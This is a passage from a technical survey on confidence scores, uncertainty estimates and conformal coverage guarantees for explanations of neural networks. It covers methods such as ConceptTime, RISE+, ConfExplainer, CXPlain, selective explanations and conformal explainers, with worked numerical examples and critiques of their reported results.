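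A distance can also increase with detection skill on one network and decrease with it on another. Besides entropy, Biswas measured how much the distribution of a detector's outputs on each generator differed from its outputs on familiar reference data. With the same reference data, the correlation between this difference and detection skill was 0.96 for Xception and −0.34 for EfficientNet-B4. Xception was best at detecting the generators with the largest differences. A threshold tuned on one network would have picked out the wrong generators on the other.

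#### Distance to learned prototypes

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, built a distance score into a classifier for signals such as brain recordings and smartphone movement data. Their system, ConceptTime, splits a signal into K segments and describes each by how it differs from a forecast. It compares each description with a small set of prototypes, which are the centres of clusters found in the training data. A small classifier then makes its prediction from the similarities to the prototypes. If dⱼ is the distance from segment j to its nearest prototype, the fidelity score is:

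F(x) = exp(−(d₁ + … + d_K) / (Kτ))

Here τ is the median distance in the training data. A signal whose segments all lie at the median distance scores 0.37, and one whose segments lie twice as far away scores 0.14.

The researchers added noise to smartphone recordings and checked how often a noisy recording scored lower than an ordinary one. This proportion, which would be 0.5 by chance, rose from 0.864 to 0.992 as the noise factor grew from 0.5 to 2. The same measure for the classifier's own confidence stayed near chance. They also used the score to detect changes in operating conditions in recordings of machine bearings.

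These tests measure whether the score detects unusual inputs, not whether the explanations of those inputs are wrong. There is reason to think the explanations are right, because ConceptTime is interpretable by design rather than explained post hoc, and its classifier receives only the similarities that the user sees. The similarities depend on relative distances. With τ set to 1, a segment at distances of 1 and 2 from two prototypes gets similarities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so does a segment at distances of 11 and 12. The explanation is accurate in both cases because the classifier used those numbers, but the second segment resembles neither prototype, and only the fidelity score shows this.

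The score did less to distinguish important segments from unimportant ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues deleted the segments closest to a prototype first and measured how fast accuracy fell. A lower area under the curve is better. On brain recordings, the fidelity score had the lowest area, at 0.804. On smartphone data, its area was 0.418, slightly worse than a SHAP variant's 0.411.

#### Weighting the copies

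Distance scores can also apply to the altered copies that an explainer makes. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, gave each copy an inlier score s between 0 and 1 and multiplied the network's output by it. They computed s by using a second network to measure how similar the copy's internal features were to those typical of any class, then rescaling the result so that the original image scores 1 and a completely grey image scores 0.

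One of the modified explainers is RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and adds up the masks, weighting each by the probability the network still gives the class. The modified version, RISE⁺, multiplies each weight by s. The table shows the deletion score, where lower is better, and a second version that multiplies the network's output by s.

| Images and network | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE⁺ | Modified deletion, RISE | Modified deletion, RISE⁺ |
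|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

On the ordinary measure, RISE⁺ was slightly better on ImageNet and clearly worse on VOC. It did better in every comparison on the modified measure, but that measure uses the same inlier score as the method, so this advantage may come from the shared score. Participants in a 39-person study strongly preferred the RISE⁺ heatmaps. However, the study used images selected for visible differences between the heatmaps, and a preference for one heatmap does not show that it is more faithful.

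Multiplying by s counts a copy's unfamiliarity as evidence against the class, when it is only a lack of evidence. In the brain scan example from earlier, the network gave 0.95 to the whole scan, 0.30 with the healthy patch hidden and 0.20 with the tumour hidden. Occlusion, which the researchers also modified, scores each patch by how much the output falls when it is hidden, which gives 0.65 for the healthy patch and 0.75 for the tumour. If both copies have s = 0.5, the modified version gives 0.95 − 0.30 · 0.5 = 0.80 for the healthy patch and 0.95 − 0.20 · 0.5 = 0.85 for the tumour. The healthy patch now looks more important than before, and the gap between the patches has halved. The method relies on networks being too confident on unfamiliar copies, but in this example the network is not confident enough. In LIME, it would make more sense to use s to reduce a copy's weight in the regression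 and leave its output unchanged.

The rescaling also means that the inlier score can't be used to detect an unusual input, because the original image always scores 1. The batch-wise rescaling that Gupta and colleagues used has the same weakness.

### Unusual inputs and wrong explanations

A familiar input can have a wrong explanation, as the brain scan did, and an unusual one can have a right explanation, as with the slope at x = 2. How much a distance score helps to catch wrong explanations depends on how often unusual inputs and wrong explanations occur together. Suppose explanations are wrong for 40% of unusual inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and a score flags every unusual input and no familiar ones. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unusual, deferring the flagged inputs removes 40 wrong explanations and 60 right ones but misses 90 wrong ones, so it catches only 31% of the errors. If half of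 the inputs are unusual, it removes 200 wrong explanations and 300 right ones and misses 50 wrong ones, so it catches 80%. The score is much more useful under heavy shift, though using it also removes more right explanations.

Real scores are imperfect, and nobody knows the two error rates in advance. Measuring them requires checking whether a sample of explanations is faithful on both familiar and unusual inputs, which most of the studies above did not do. Even a large sample of correct predictions is not a substitute, because a network can predict well while its explanations fail, as a proof in a later section shows. A low distance score or high uncertainty is a good reason to tell the user that the network has little experience with such inputs, but the explanation's accuracy needs a separate check, such as the misfit that BayesLIME reports.

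## Scores learned together with the explainer

LIME and SHAP compute each explanation from scratch. Other explainers are networks trained to output an explanation in a single pass, and some also learn to output a confidence score for it. This score takes little compute and reflects the explanation as well as the input. However, it is a learned function, so its value on an unfamiliar input depends on how it extrapolates.

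### Explaining a graph by a subgraph

Much of this work concerns graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node, and each layer updates that list using the neighbouring nodes' lists. After three layers, an atom's list reflects atoms up to three bonds away. To classify the whole graph, the network combines all the nodes' lists into one, called an embedding.

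The usual explanation of a graph neural network's prediction, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), is the small subgraph most informative about that prediction. For a network that recognizes molecules containing benzene, this subgraph should be the benzene ring. GNNExplainer finds a subgraph by adjusting a weight on every edge, starting afresh for each graph. PGExplainer instead trains a small network on many graphs to output the edge weights, so it can explain a new graph in one pass.

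A graph network's confidence in its prediction is a poor substitute for confidence in the explanation. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), nodes that the network classified with a probability of at least 0.9 tended to have less accurate explanations than other nodes. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of networks that analyse brain connections, still lists confidence intervals for graph explanations as a priority for future work and proposes computing a full probability distribution over the attributions. ConfExplainer, a method from 2025, uses less computation by training a second network to output a confidence score.

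### The graph information bottleneck

Many graph explainers train on an objective called the graph information bottleneck (GIB). Let G be the graph, G′ a candidate subgraph and Y the label. In its usual form, the objective is:

minimize over G′: I(G; G′) − α·I(G′; Y)

I is mutual information. I(G′; Y) measures how much information the subgraph gives about the label, and its minus sign means that a more informative subgraph lowers the loss. I(G; G′) measures how much of the whole graph the subgraph retains, so it penalizes large subgraphs, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(G; G′), the whole molecule would count as a perfect explanation, because it contains the ring.

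In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied graph networks that output their own explanatory subgraph. Networks trained from different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations, which they traced to redundant parts that weak size constraints allowed into the explanations.

ConfExplainer extends the objective to GIB-CC, the graph information bottleneck with confidence constraints. One training step works as follows:

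1. The explainer outputs a weight for each edge, which together form G′.
2. A confidence module, a small network, receives the graph's embedding and G′ and outputs a confidence for each edge, C.
3. The program blends the explanation with random noise Gʳ, edge by edge: G̃ = C·G′ + (1 − C)·Gʳ. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1.
4. It computes the loss L = L_GIB + λ·L_C. The bottleneck loss L_GIB now takes the blended graph G̃ into account, and the confidence loss L_C depends on both the confidence scores and the edge weights.
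5. It updates either the explainer or the confidence module and keeps the other frozen, alternating between them. Training both at once could lead to a trivial solution, because both affect L_C.

Suppose an edge has weight 0.8 and the noise drawn for it is −0.3. A confidence of 0.9 gives a blended weight of 0.69, close to the original, while a confidence of 0.1 gives −0.19, which is mostly noise. Low confidence on an edge that matters for the label makes G̃ less informative, so L_GIB favours high confidence on such edges.

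The theory establishes that adding confidence and noise does not change what the bottleneck optimizes, provided that they carry no information about the label beyond what G′ already contains:

I(C, Gʳ; Y | G′) = 0

The noise meets this condition because it is independent of everything else. C meets it under the bottleneck's assumption that G′ contains all the information in G about the label. Since C is computed from G and G′ alone, it can't add any information about the label.

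This argument would hold for any confidence module with the same inputs, even one that gave 0.9 to every wrong edge and 0.1 to every right one. The theory therefore shows that the extra module does not harm the objective, but it provides no evidence that the module's output tracks correctness.

The ConfExplainer paper also acknowledges that the condition may fail under severe distribution shift, when G′ loses information about the label. Suppose a molecule's label depends on a fluoride and a carbonyl group, and the explanation includes only the fluoride. The confidence module receives the embedding of the whole molecule, so C can depend on whether the carbonyl group is present and carry information that G′ lacks. The equivalence then fails when a user most needs the score.

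### What the experiments on ConfExplainer tested

The experiments used four molecular datasets and one artificial dataset, BA-2motifs, in which each graph contains one of two planted shapes. In each dataset, chemistry or the construction of the data determines which edges should matter, such as those of a benzene ring. The researchers trained a three-layer graph network on 80% of each dataset and explained its predictions on the whole dataset, so most of the explained graphs were also training graphs.

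They measured how often an explanation ranked an edge from the known pattern above an edge outside it. Random ranking would score 0.5. They also reported the calibration error. The ensemble column in the table gives the better of two kinds of ensemble, both of which average the results of several trained models.

| Dataset | Match with pattern, PGExplainer | Match, ensemble | Match, ConfExplainer | Calibration error, PGExplainer | Calibration error, ConfExplainer |
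|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.882 | 0.816 | 0.972 | 0.655 | 0.786 |
| MUTAG (mutagenic molecules) | 0.653 | 0.688 | 0.901 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Benzene | 0.776 | 0.786 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.548 | 0.557 | 0.593 | 0.954 | 0.032 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.731 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.676 | 0.009 |

ConfExplainer's explanations matched the known patterns best on four datasets, by a wide margin on MUTAG, and came close to the best on Benzene. It took about twice as long to train as PGExplainer, while the ensembles took three to five times as long. Matching the known pattern does not quite measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation would score badly if the network had learned to recognize benzene by some other feature.

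The confidence loss does not always improve the explainer. On MUTAG, the match rose from 0.62 without the loss to 0.90 with a loss weight of λ = 0.001, then hardly changed up to λ = 1,000. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the match at λ = 100, the setting in the table, was 0.59, lower than both the 0.70 without the loss and the 0.77 at λ = 0.001.

The calibration results are even less clear, with very small errors on the two carbonyl datasets and very large ones on the other three. The developers respond that calibration error measures uncertainty about predictions rather than confidence in an explanation, and that they did not optimize for it. But calibration applies to any score for a yes-or-no event, including whether an edge belongs to the pattern, so this distinction doesn't excuse the large errors.

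The calibration errors probably do not test the confidence module, since GNNExplainer and PGExplainer have no such module and receive calibration errors too. The calculation presumably uses the edge weights. Two other measures on MUTAG are also inconsistent. ConfExplainer has a Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, of 0.94, so the probabilities are off by about 0.97 and the average negative log-likelihood should be at least 3.5. The reported value is 0.68, which probabilities near one half would give. The two figures can't describe the same yes-or-no probabilities, so the very low calibration errors need caution as well.

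The only systematic test of the confidence scores themselves used artificial shift, created by perturbing the graphs' node features by a constant ε between 0 and 1. As ε increased, the average confidence fell smoothly, while the match between ConfExplainer's explanations and the known pattern held steady at first and then dropped sharply. PGExplainer's match dropped at a smaller ε and fell to 0, meaning it ranked the pattern's edges below all others, whereas ConfExplainer's fell only to chance.

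This result is useful because an explainer that returns noise is less misleading than one that reverses the ranking. But like the main result on uncertainty gating, it is limited as evidence about the score because it compares averages at different noise levels, not individual explanations. A constant disturbance of every feature is also easier to recognize than a natural shift, such as from small molecules to large ones.

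In one example, adding noise to a graph's embedding reduced the explanation's confidence score from 0.86 to 0.53 and then to 0.04, while the explanation stayed accurate until the noise level passed 0.1. It is encouraging that confidence fell before the explanation failed, but a user who rejected every explanation scoring below 0.6 would have discarded a correct one. In two other examples, a correct explanation scored 0.86 and a wrong one scored 0.29, but these scores may not be comparable because they come from confidence modules trained separately on different datasets.

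The experiments show that training with a confidence module often improves the explainer. They do not show that an explanation with a confidence of 0.86 is right 86% of the time, or that the score ranks explanations correctly within one dataset.

### Uncertainty from several trained explainers

An older method gets its uncertainty from several copies of the explainer. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, trained a network to predict how much each feature reduces another network's error. For each training input, they hide one feature at a time and record the increase in the loss:

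Δᵢ = (loss without feature i) − (loss with all features)

Dividing each Δᵢ by their sum gives shares that add up to 1. For example, if the loss is 0.1 with all three features and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 when each is removed in turn, the increases Δᵢ are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. CXPlain learns to predict these shares from the input alone. Preparing the targets takes p + 1 queries for each training input with p features, but explaining a new input takes only one pass and needs no label.

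To estimate uncertainty, Schwab and Karlen train a bootstrap ensemble of M explainers, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original training set. They report the median attribution and use the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. All M explainers describe the same network, so the spread reflects how much an explainer's output depends on its training sample. Unlike the spread across retrained networks, it does not include uncertainty about the network.

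The CXPlain paper tested its confidence intervals on a network that separates handwritten 8s from 3s. For each of 100 new images, it ranked the pixels by the actual effect of hiding them and compared this ranking with CXPlain's. Pixels with wider intervals tended to have larger ranking errors. The correlation was significant with an ensemble of five explainers and stronger with 100.

Schwab and Karlen treat a high correlation as a sign of good calibration, but intervals a hundred times narrower would have the same correlation and almost no coverage. They tested only the most important 2.5% of pixels, on images from the same dataset as the training images.

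The intervals also can't reveal an error in the targets. In the brain scan example, the network gave 0.95 to the whole scan, 0.30 with the healthy patch hidden and 0.20 with the tumour hidden. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, hiding the healthy patch raises it by 1.15 and hiding the tumour raises it by 1.56, so the healthy patch gets a share of 43%. Its share would have been 0 if hiding it had left the output at 0.95. Every explainer in the ensemble learns from targets like these, so they could all predict 43%, which would make the interval narrow.

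### Predicting when the fast explainer fails

A learned explainer that imitates a slower one has a clear standard of correctness, which is the slower explainer's output. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, use this to decide when to trust the fast version. Their fast explainers predict Shapley values in one pass, and their reference is Kernel SHAP run for thousands of queries, or until it converges. They propose two uncertainty scores:

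- Deep uncertainty trains the fast explainer 20 times from different random seeds and averages, over the features, the variance of the attributions.
- Learned uncertainty trains another network to predict the squared error of the fast explainer from the input. Since the slow reference would be too expensive to compute for every training example, the targets come from a moderately accurate sampling method.

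The program then chooses a threshold on a separate calibration set so that a desired share α of inputs keep the fast explanation. If the sampling method needs n queries and the user allows an average of B queries per input, α must be at least (n + 1 − B)/n, which is 70% for n = 100 and B = 31.

For the remaining inputs, the method does not simply switch to sampling. It combines the fast explanation A with a sampled one M:

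λ·A + (1 − λ)·M

It fits λ on the calibration set, separately for each range of uncertainty, to bring the combination as close as possible to a more accurate sampled explanation. When the errors of A and M are unrelated, the best λ is M's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. For example, if A has a squared error of 0.03 and M has 0.06, then λ = 2/3, and the combination has a squared error of (2/3)²·0.03 + (1/3)²·0.06 = 0.02, which is lower than that of either explanation alone.

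The table shows the average squared error of the fast explanations for all inputs, and the level that Monteiro Paes and colleagues could keep this error below for the half of inputs with the lowest uncertainty.

| Dataset | All inputs | Most trusted half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

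On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty selected inputs almost as well as an oracle that knew the true errors. This is the best evidence for any learned score in this section, because the experiment tests whether the score identifies the bad explanations in a dataset and compares the result with the best possible one. Selection worked less consistently when explanations were judged by how they ranked the features. Some explanations with a large squared error still ranked the features correctly, so a user who cares only about the ranking would be better served by a score trained on ranking errors.

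The reference is a Shapley value, which depends on hidden features. A low uncertainty score therefore indicates that the fast explanation is close to SHAP's, which can still misrepresent the network. The study randomly split 4,000 examples into training, calibration and test sets, so it did not test the score under distribution shift.

### Grading an explainer by generalization

A different approach uses distribution shift as the test itself. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from the idea that the real cause of a label keeps predicting it when the data change, while accidental correlations may not. If an explainer identifies the cause, a network trained to rely on its explanations should generalize better. The procedure is:

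1. Sort the graphs by a property such as molecular weight, divide them into four groups, and train a network on one group.
2. Run the explainer on that network, keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph, and find the connected fragment that appears most often. Mark every occurrence of this fragment as important.
3. Train a new network with an added penalty on the gradients at unmarked nodes, which discourages it from using them.
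4. Compare the performance P of the two networks on the other groups.

The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative improvement:

EGS = 100% · (P_guided − P_base) / P_base

If performance on unfamiliar groups rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks, covering four datasets, four network designs and eight explainers. When they used the known patterns instead of an explainer's output, one of the designs improved in every setting in their main table, by 0.01% to 10.58%. Most explainers also improved performance on MUTAG, but by much less than the known patterns did, and one explainer made it worse in two groups.

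The reported scores are probably too high because, for each training group, Zhang and colleagues report the highest score among the other three groups. If the explanations were useless and the three scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would still average about 2.5 points. Eleven of the 32 scores for the known patterns are below that level.

The score also depends on steps that have little to do with the explainer. On one artificial dataset, the most common fragment was often a chain of three nodes. Such chains occur almost everywhere, so the procedure marked all nodes as important, the penalty had no effect, and many explainers scored zero. In another case, even the known patterns lowered the performance of one network design, which may be poorly suited to that kind of guidance.

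A faithful explainer would fail this test if the network it explains relies on an accidental correlation. Its explanations will highlight that correlation, and training another network on them will not help that network generalize. The score therefore measures whether explanations identify causes in the world. Because it rates an explainer on a whole dataset and requires labelled data from several distributions, it can help someone choose an explainer but can't be used to tell whether a particular explanation is unreliable.

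### When a shift misleads both networks

An explainer and its confidence score are usually learned from the same training data, which may not determine either one on unfamiliar inputs. The explainer could then return a wrong explanation with a confidence of 0.9. An ensemble of explainers offers some protection because its members may extrapolate differently.

Passing the input to a slower method does not fully solve the problem either. In the earlier example, calibration data gave the fast explanation a weight of 2/3. Suppose its squared error rises from 0.03 to 0.30 on shifted data, while the sampled explanation's error stays at 0.06. With the same weights, the combination has an error of (2/3)²·0.30 + (1/3)²·0.06 = 0.14, more than twice that of sampling alone. If the uncertainty score does not rise, the fast explanation is used alone, with an error of 0.30.

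None of the studies above measured how often this happens, but studies of confidence in predictions give some indication:

- In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), the best signal for detecting errors in familiar financial text separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.922, where 0.5 is chance. On news and tweets it fell to 0.633 and 0.615. A weaker model's signal started at 0.801 and fell only to 0.690 and 0.721.
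- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images. The gap between deferral by confidence and perfect deferral rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under shift, because many of the new errors were confident ones.
- *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also found that deferral fell further short of the ideal as the shift grew.

*ReVar3R* (2026) estimates uncertainty in three-dimensional reconstructions by perturbing the input, which requires no training but takes about ten times as much computation as a single pass. On outdoor driving scenes very unlike the training data, its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual error, compared with 0.44 for a trained uncertainty module. But the trained module did better on another dataset with widely spaced camera views, and it was also better calibrated in its training domain. An untrained score is therefore not always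 more reliable under shift.

*Legible Failures* (2026) provides evidence in favour of learned scores. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect errors. They then tested it without retraining under three controlled shifts, which changed the vocabulary, the distracting text and the amount of interference. The probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models under each shift, with an average advantage of 0.100. When they combined two shifts, the advantage remained on five of the six models. Because the shifts were controlled, the probe could still fail under a larger change in the data.

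One possible repair is to make the uncertainty estimate depend on the new data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, do this with a Bayesian prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, so that uncertainty rises far from the training data. They simulate shifts by drawing small random samples from the training set. Their method improved uncertainty estimates for predictions, and a learned explainer could in principle use the same approach.

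The learned scores from selective explanations are much easier to check on new data than those from ConfExplainer. Someone using selective explanations could run the slow explainer on a few hundred new inputs, measure the fast explainer's errors, and refit the threshold and the weights without human labels. ConfExplainer has no slower reference explainer, so checking its scores on new molecules would require either experts to mark the relevant atoms or a deletion test. A deletion test gives the network incomplete molecules, which may themselves be unlike its training data.

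## Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval that contains the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Unlike BayesLIME's intervals, conformal intervals do not rely on an assumed distribution of errors, and their guarantee holds for any network and any number of examples. The method is harder to apply to explanations because it needs examples whose true values can be computed, and the true value of an explanation depends on what it is supposed to describe.

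### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network that predicts a number:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep another part as a calibration set.
2. For each calibration example, compute the error, which is the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value.
3. Sort the n errors. For a 90% target, pick the one with rank 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up.
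4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration errors the rank is 90, so the 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of every interval. The proof uses only the ranks of the errors and requires exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration errors and the new error are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error with probability 90%. Exchangeability holds if all the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the errors are then large and the intervals wide.

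The 90% is an average over calibration sets and over inputs. With 99 calibration examples, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also differ between kinds of input even when the average is 90%, as with the familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the first section. On census income data with a 90% target, the simplest variant of *CONFEX* (2025), a method for counterfactual explanations, had 90% coverage overall, but its coverage was 4 points below the target when measured within bins and 13 points below in a simulation.

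### Covering the explanation of the true model

One candidate for the true value is the explanation of the true model, the unknown rule that generated the data. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, chose this target for scientific questions, such as which atmospheric conditions signal rain. Nobody knows the true explanation for a real dataset, so there are no calibration errors to sort. Their conformal method simulates them:

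1. Choose a prior distribution over models, such as networks with random weights, and draw a model from it.
2. Use the drawn model to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a network on these labels in the usual way.
4. Explain both the drawn model and the trained network, and record the distance between the two explanations.
5. Repeat this, for example 100 times, and pick the distance with the conformal rank. The interval extends that far on either side of the explanation of the network trained on the real labels.

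The interval contains the true model's explanation at the chosen rate if the true model is drawn from the prior. The rate is an average over models and datasets, so it may not hold for a particular dataset. Marx and colleagues also offer a Bayesian method, which guarantees coverage given the actual data but requires exact draws from the posterior. Their frequentist method needs no prior. It collects all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one and reports the full range of their explanations.

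The methods were tested on 100 linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. Each dataset had 100 examples, and the target coverage was 95%.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (refit the model many times and use the spread) | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive result is a reason for caution about ensembles, because their spread is the same kind of interval. In one illustration, only one of the two highly correlated features affected the outcome, but the refitted models consistently underestimated its importance. They probably split the credit between the two features each time, so their estimates were similar but all wrong.

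The guarantee depends on how well the prior matches the true models. When the true models had a different mean from the prior, the Bayesian method's coverage fell to 75.1%, while the conformal method's rose to 98.7%. When the true models varied less than the prior allowed, both methods' coverage stayed above the target. Marx and colleagues did not test true models that vary more than the prior allows, which would probably make the conformal intervals too narrow. They also note that choosing a meaningful prior for a neural network's weights is difficult.

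Unusually, an unfamiliar input does not break exchangeability for this method, because its calibration examples are simulated models rather than other inputs. In the earlier example of a network trained between −1 and 1 and explained at x = 2, every simulated network would be trained on the same range and explained at the same input. The recorded distances would therefore include extrapolation errors, and the interval would widen. This follows from the procedure, but none of the study's four experiments tested it. As with an ensemble, the interval would still be narrow if the networks all extrapolated alike. The method also requires about 100 extra training runs.

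On real data, the intervals were informative for only some datasets. For a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, they clearly showed that displacement, horsepower and weight were important. For a protein dataset, they overlapped so much that the features could not be ranked.

### Covering the network's own behaviour

Someone debugging a network wants to know what this network does, whether or not it matches the world. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use a criterion that a program can check without a known true explanation. An explanation is a region of the image, and it succeeds if the network makes the same prediction when the rest of the image is blank. The method has four steps:

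1. Compute an attribution for every pixel of each calibration image.
2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to preserve the prediction.
3. Choose one common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of the calibration images.
4. For a new image, keep the pixels whose attributions reach the common threshold.

The theorem guarantees that the method leaves out something needed for the prediction at most 5% of the time, averaged over images from the same distribution as the calibration set. A variant keeps or drops whole segments of the image (superpixels) instead of single pixels. The table shows results at the 95% target for FastSHAP, an explainer trained to estimate Shapley values in one forward pass.

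| Images | Share of image kept, superpixels | Prediction preserved, superpixels | Share kept, single pixels | Prediction preserved, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 24% | 93.0% | 30% | 86.9% |
| Dogs and cats | 36% | 94.9% | 19% | 88.7% |
| Imagenette (ten everyday classes) | 37% | 96.0% | 37% | 84.8% |
| Flowers | 95% | 92.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Pets | 57% | 90.5% | 82% | 87.6% |

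Many of these figures fall short of 95% by more than chance would explain. For the pets, with 936 calibration images and 2,733 test images, chance would move the result by about 0.8 percentage points, but the superpixel version is 4.5 points short.

The likely cause is a gap in the proof, which is valid only if adding more pixels never changes the prediction once the kept pixels are enough to produce it. Suppose a network recognizes a dog from the top 10% of pixels, fails with the top 20% and recognizes it again with the top 50%. The method records the threshold for 10%. If the common threshold keeps 20% of this image, the image counts as a success in the theorem even though the prediction has changed. Networks do behave erratically on partly hidden images, as the brain scan example showed. Single-pixel masks, which look least like photographs, usually did worse than superpixels. In one variant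 for the flower images, the method kept 99% of the pixels, but with two of the five explainers the prediction still changed for about a quarter of the images.

An explainer can also meet the target without explaining anything. On the animal images, superpixel regions from Kernel SHAP preserved the prediction 95.7% of the time, but they covered 94.5% of the image on average, with a spread of 22.8 points. With an average that high, the spread can be that large only if nearly every region is either the whole image or empty. The size of the region therefore matters as much as the coverage. Size also grows with the target. On the same images, FastSHAP's superpixel regions covered 14% of the image at an 85% target and 49% at a 99% target.

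### Covering an attribution

An interval can also cover the attribution itself. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, fit a model on half of the data and compute Shapley values on the other half. Each feature's interval runs between two of its ranked values, such as the 5th and 95th smallest of 99 for a 90% target. With that target, the feature's Shapley value for a new input falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time. In a simulation with ten features, the intervals reached 90% coverage for every feature.

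The interval is the same for every input, so it describes how large a feature's attributions usually are. Watson and colleagues use it to select features, since a narrow interval around zero suggests that a feature is uninformative. The interval is not a confidence score for a single explanation, because a wrong attribution of ordinary size falls inside it. Their Shapley values also explain the model's uncertainty rather than its prediction.

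Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, build intervals that vary with the input. They use Shapley values to attribute performance to modalities, which are types of data such as MRI scans. They train a predictor on each combination of modalities and value the combination by how much it reduces the loss on a given case. If the loss is 1.0 without any data and 0.4 with the MRI scan, the scan alone has a value of 0.6. The loss depends on the true label, which is not yet known for a new patient, so the Shapley value is also unknown and an interval for it is informative.

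Chandy and colleagues get the limits by fitting smooth curves to the upper and lower quantiles of the calibration values. Their lemma covers reweighted populations. For example, a weight of 1 for women and 0 for men gives the coverage among women. For any weighting that the family of curves can represent, coverage is at least the target minus a term from the smoothing. They describe this as a guarantee conditional on the input, but the lemma concerns averages over groups, and smooth curves cannot represent a group of one patient. They report no coverage figures, but they tested the intervals by using them to choose modalities. On data from 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, the prediction error fell quickly with up to two of the three modalities.

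Calibrated Explanations, which Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, describe and speed up, attaches an interval to each feature's weight. To calibrate a yes-or-no prediction, the program fits a rising curve from the network's scores to the observed labels. It does this twice, adding the new input once with the label "no" and once with "yes". One of the two labels is correct, so one of the resulting probabilities, p_low or p_high, is calibrated. The program merges them into a single estimate:

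p = p_high / (1 − p_low + p_high)

It then changes one feature, repeats the calculation and uses the difference in p as the feature's weight. Suppose the original input gives the interval 0.75 to 0.85, so p = 0.77, and changing the feature gives 0.55 to 0.65, so p = 0.59. The weight is 0.77 − 0.59 = 0.18. Subtracting the ends of the second interval from 0.77 gives the reported interval for the weight, 0.12 to 0.22.

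The guarantee covers the prediction but not the weight. The calculation treats 0.77 as exact, although that estimate has its own interval, and allowing for both intervals would give 0.10 to 0.30. The changed input may also be unlike anything in the calibration set, which breaks exchangeability even when the original input is ordinary.

The tests measured speed and consistency but not the coverage of the weights. The fast version changes the calibration set once in advance instead of changing each new input, which cut the average time per explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds on 25 classification datasets. Across repeated retraining on 31 regression datasets, the median variance of the top feature's weight was 0.0029 for Calibrated Explanations, 0.00011 for SHAP and 0.00003 for the fast version. However, in ordinary regression the fast version gives every input the same relative weights,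 which may partly explain its low variance.

### How shift breaks the guarantee

If errors at the training hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10, a 90% target gives a half-width of about 0.09. At a new hospital where errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, the same half-width covers only 45% of them. The counting argument no longer applies because a new error tends to rank above the calibration errors, and the drop in coverage can't be detected from the interval itself.

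None of the studies above reports coverage for shifted inputs. Watson and colleagues came closest when they added noise to one feature in the test data of four small datasets. That feature's Shapley values became strongly positive or negative, and intervals from the original data would probably have missed many of them. A study of competence envelopes, covered in a later section, did measure a loss of coverage under drift.

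### Weighting the calibration data

If the mix of inputs changes but everything else stays the same, weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee. The weight of an input x is the density ratio:

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the calibration data)

Calibration examples that are common in the new data then count for more. For a 90% target, the half-width is the smallest q that satisfies:

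(total weight of calibration errors up to q) / (total calibration weight + weight of the new input) ≥ 0.9

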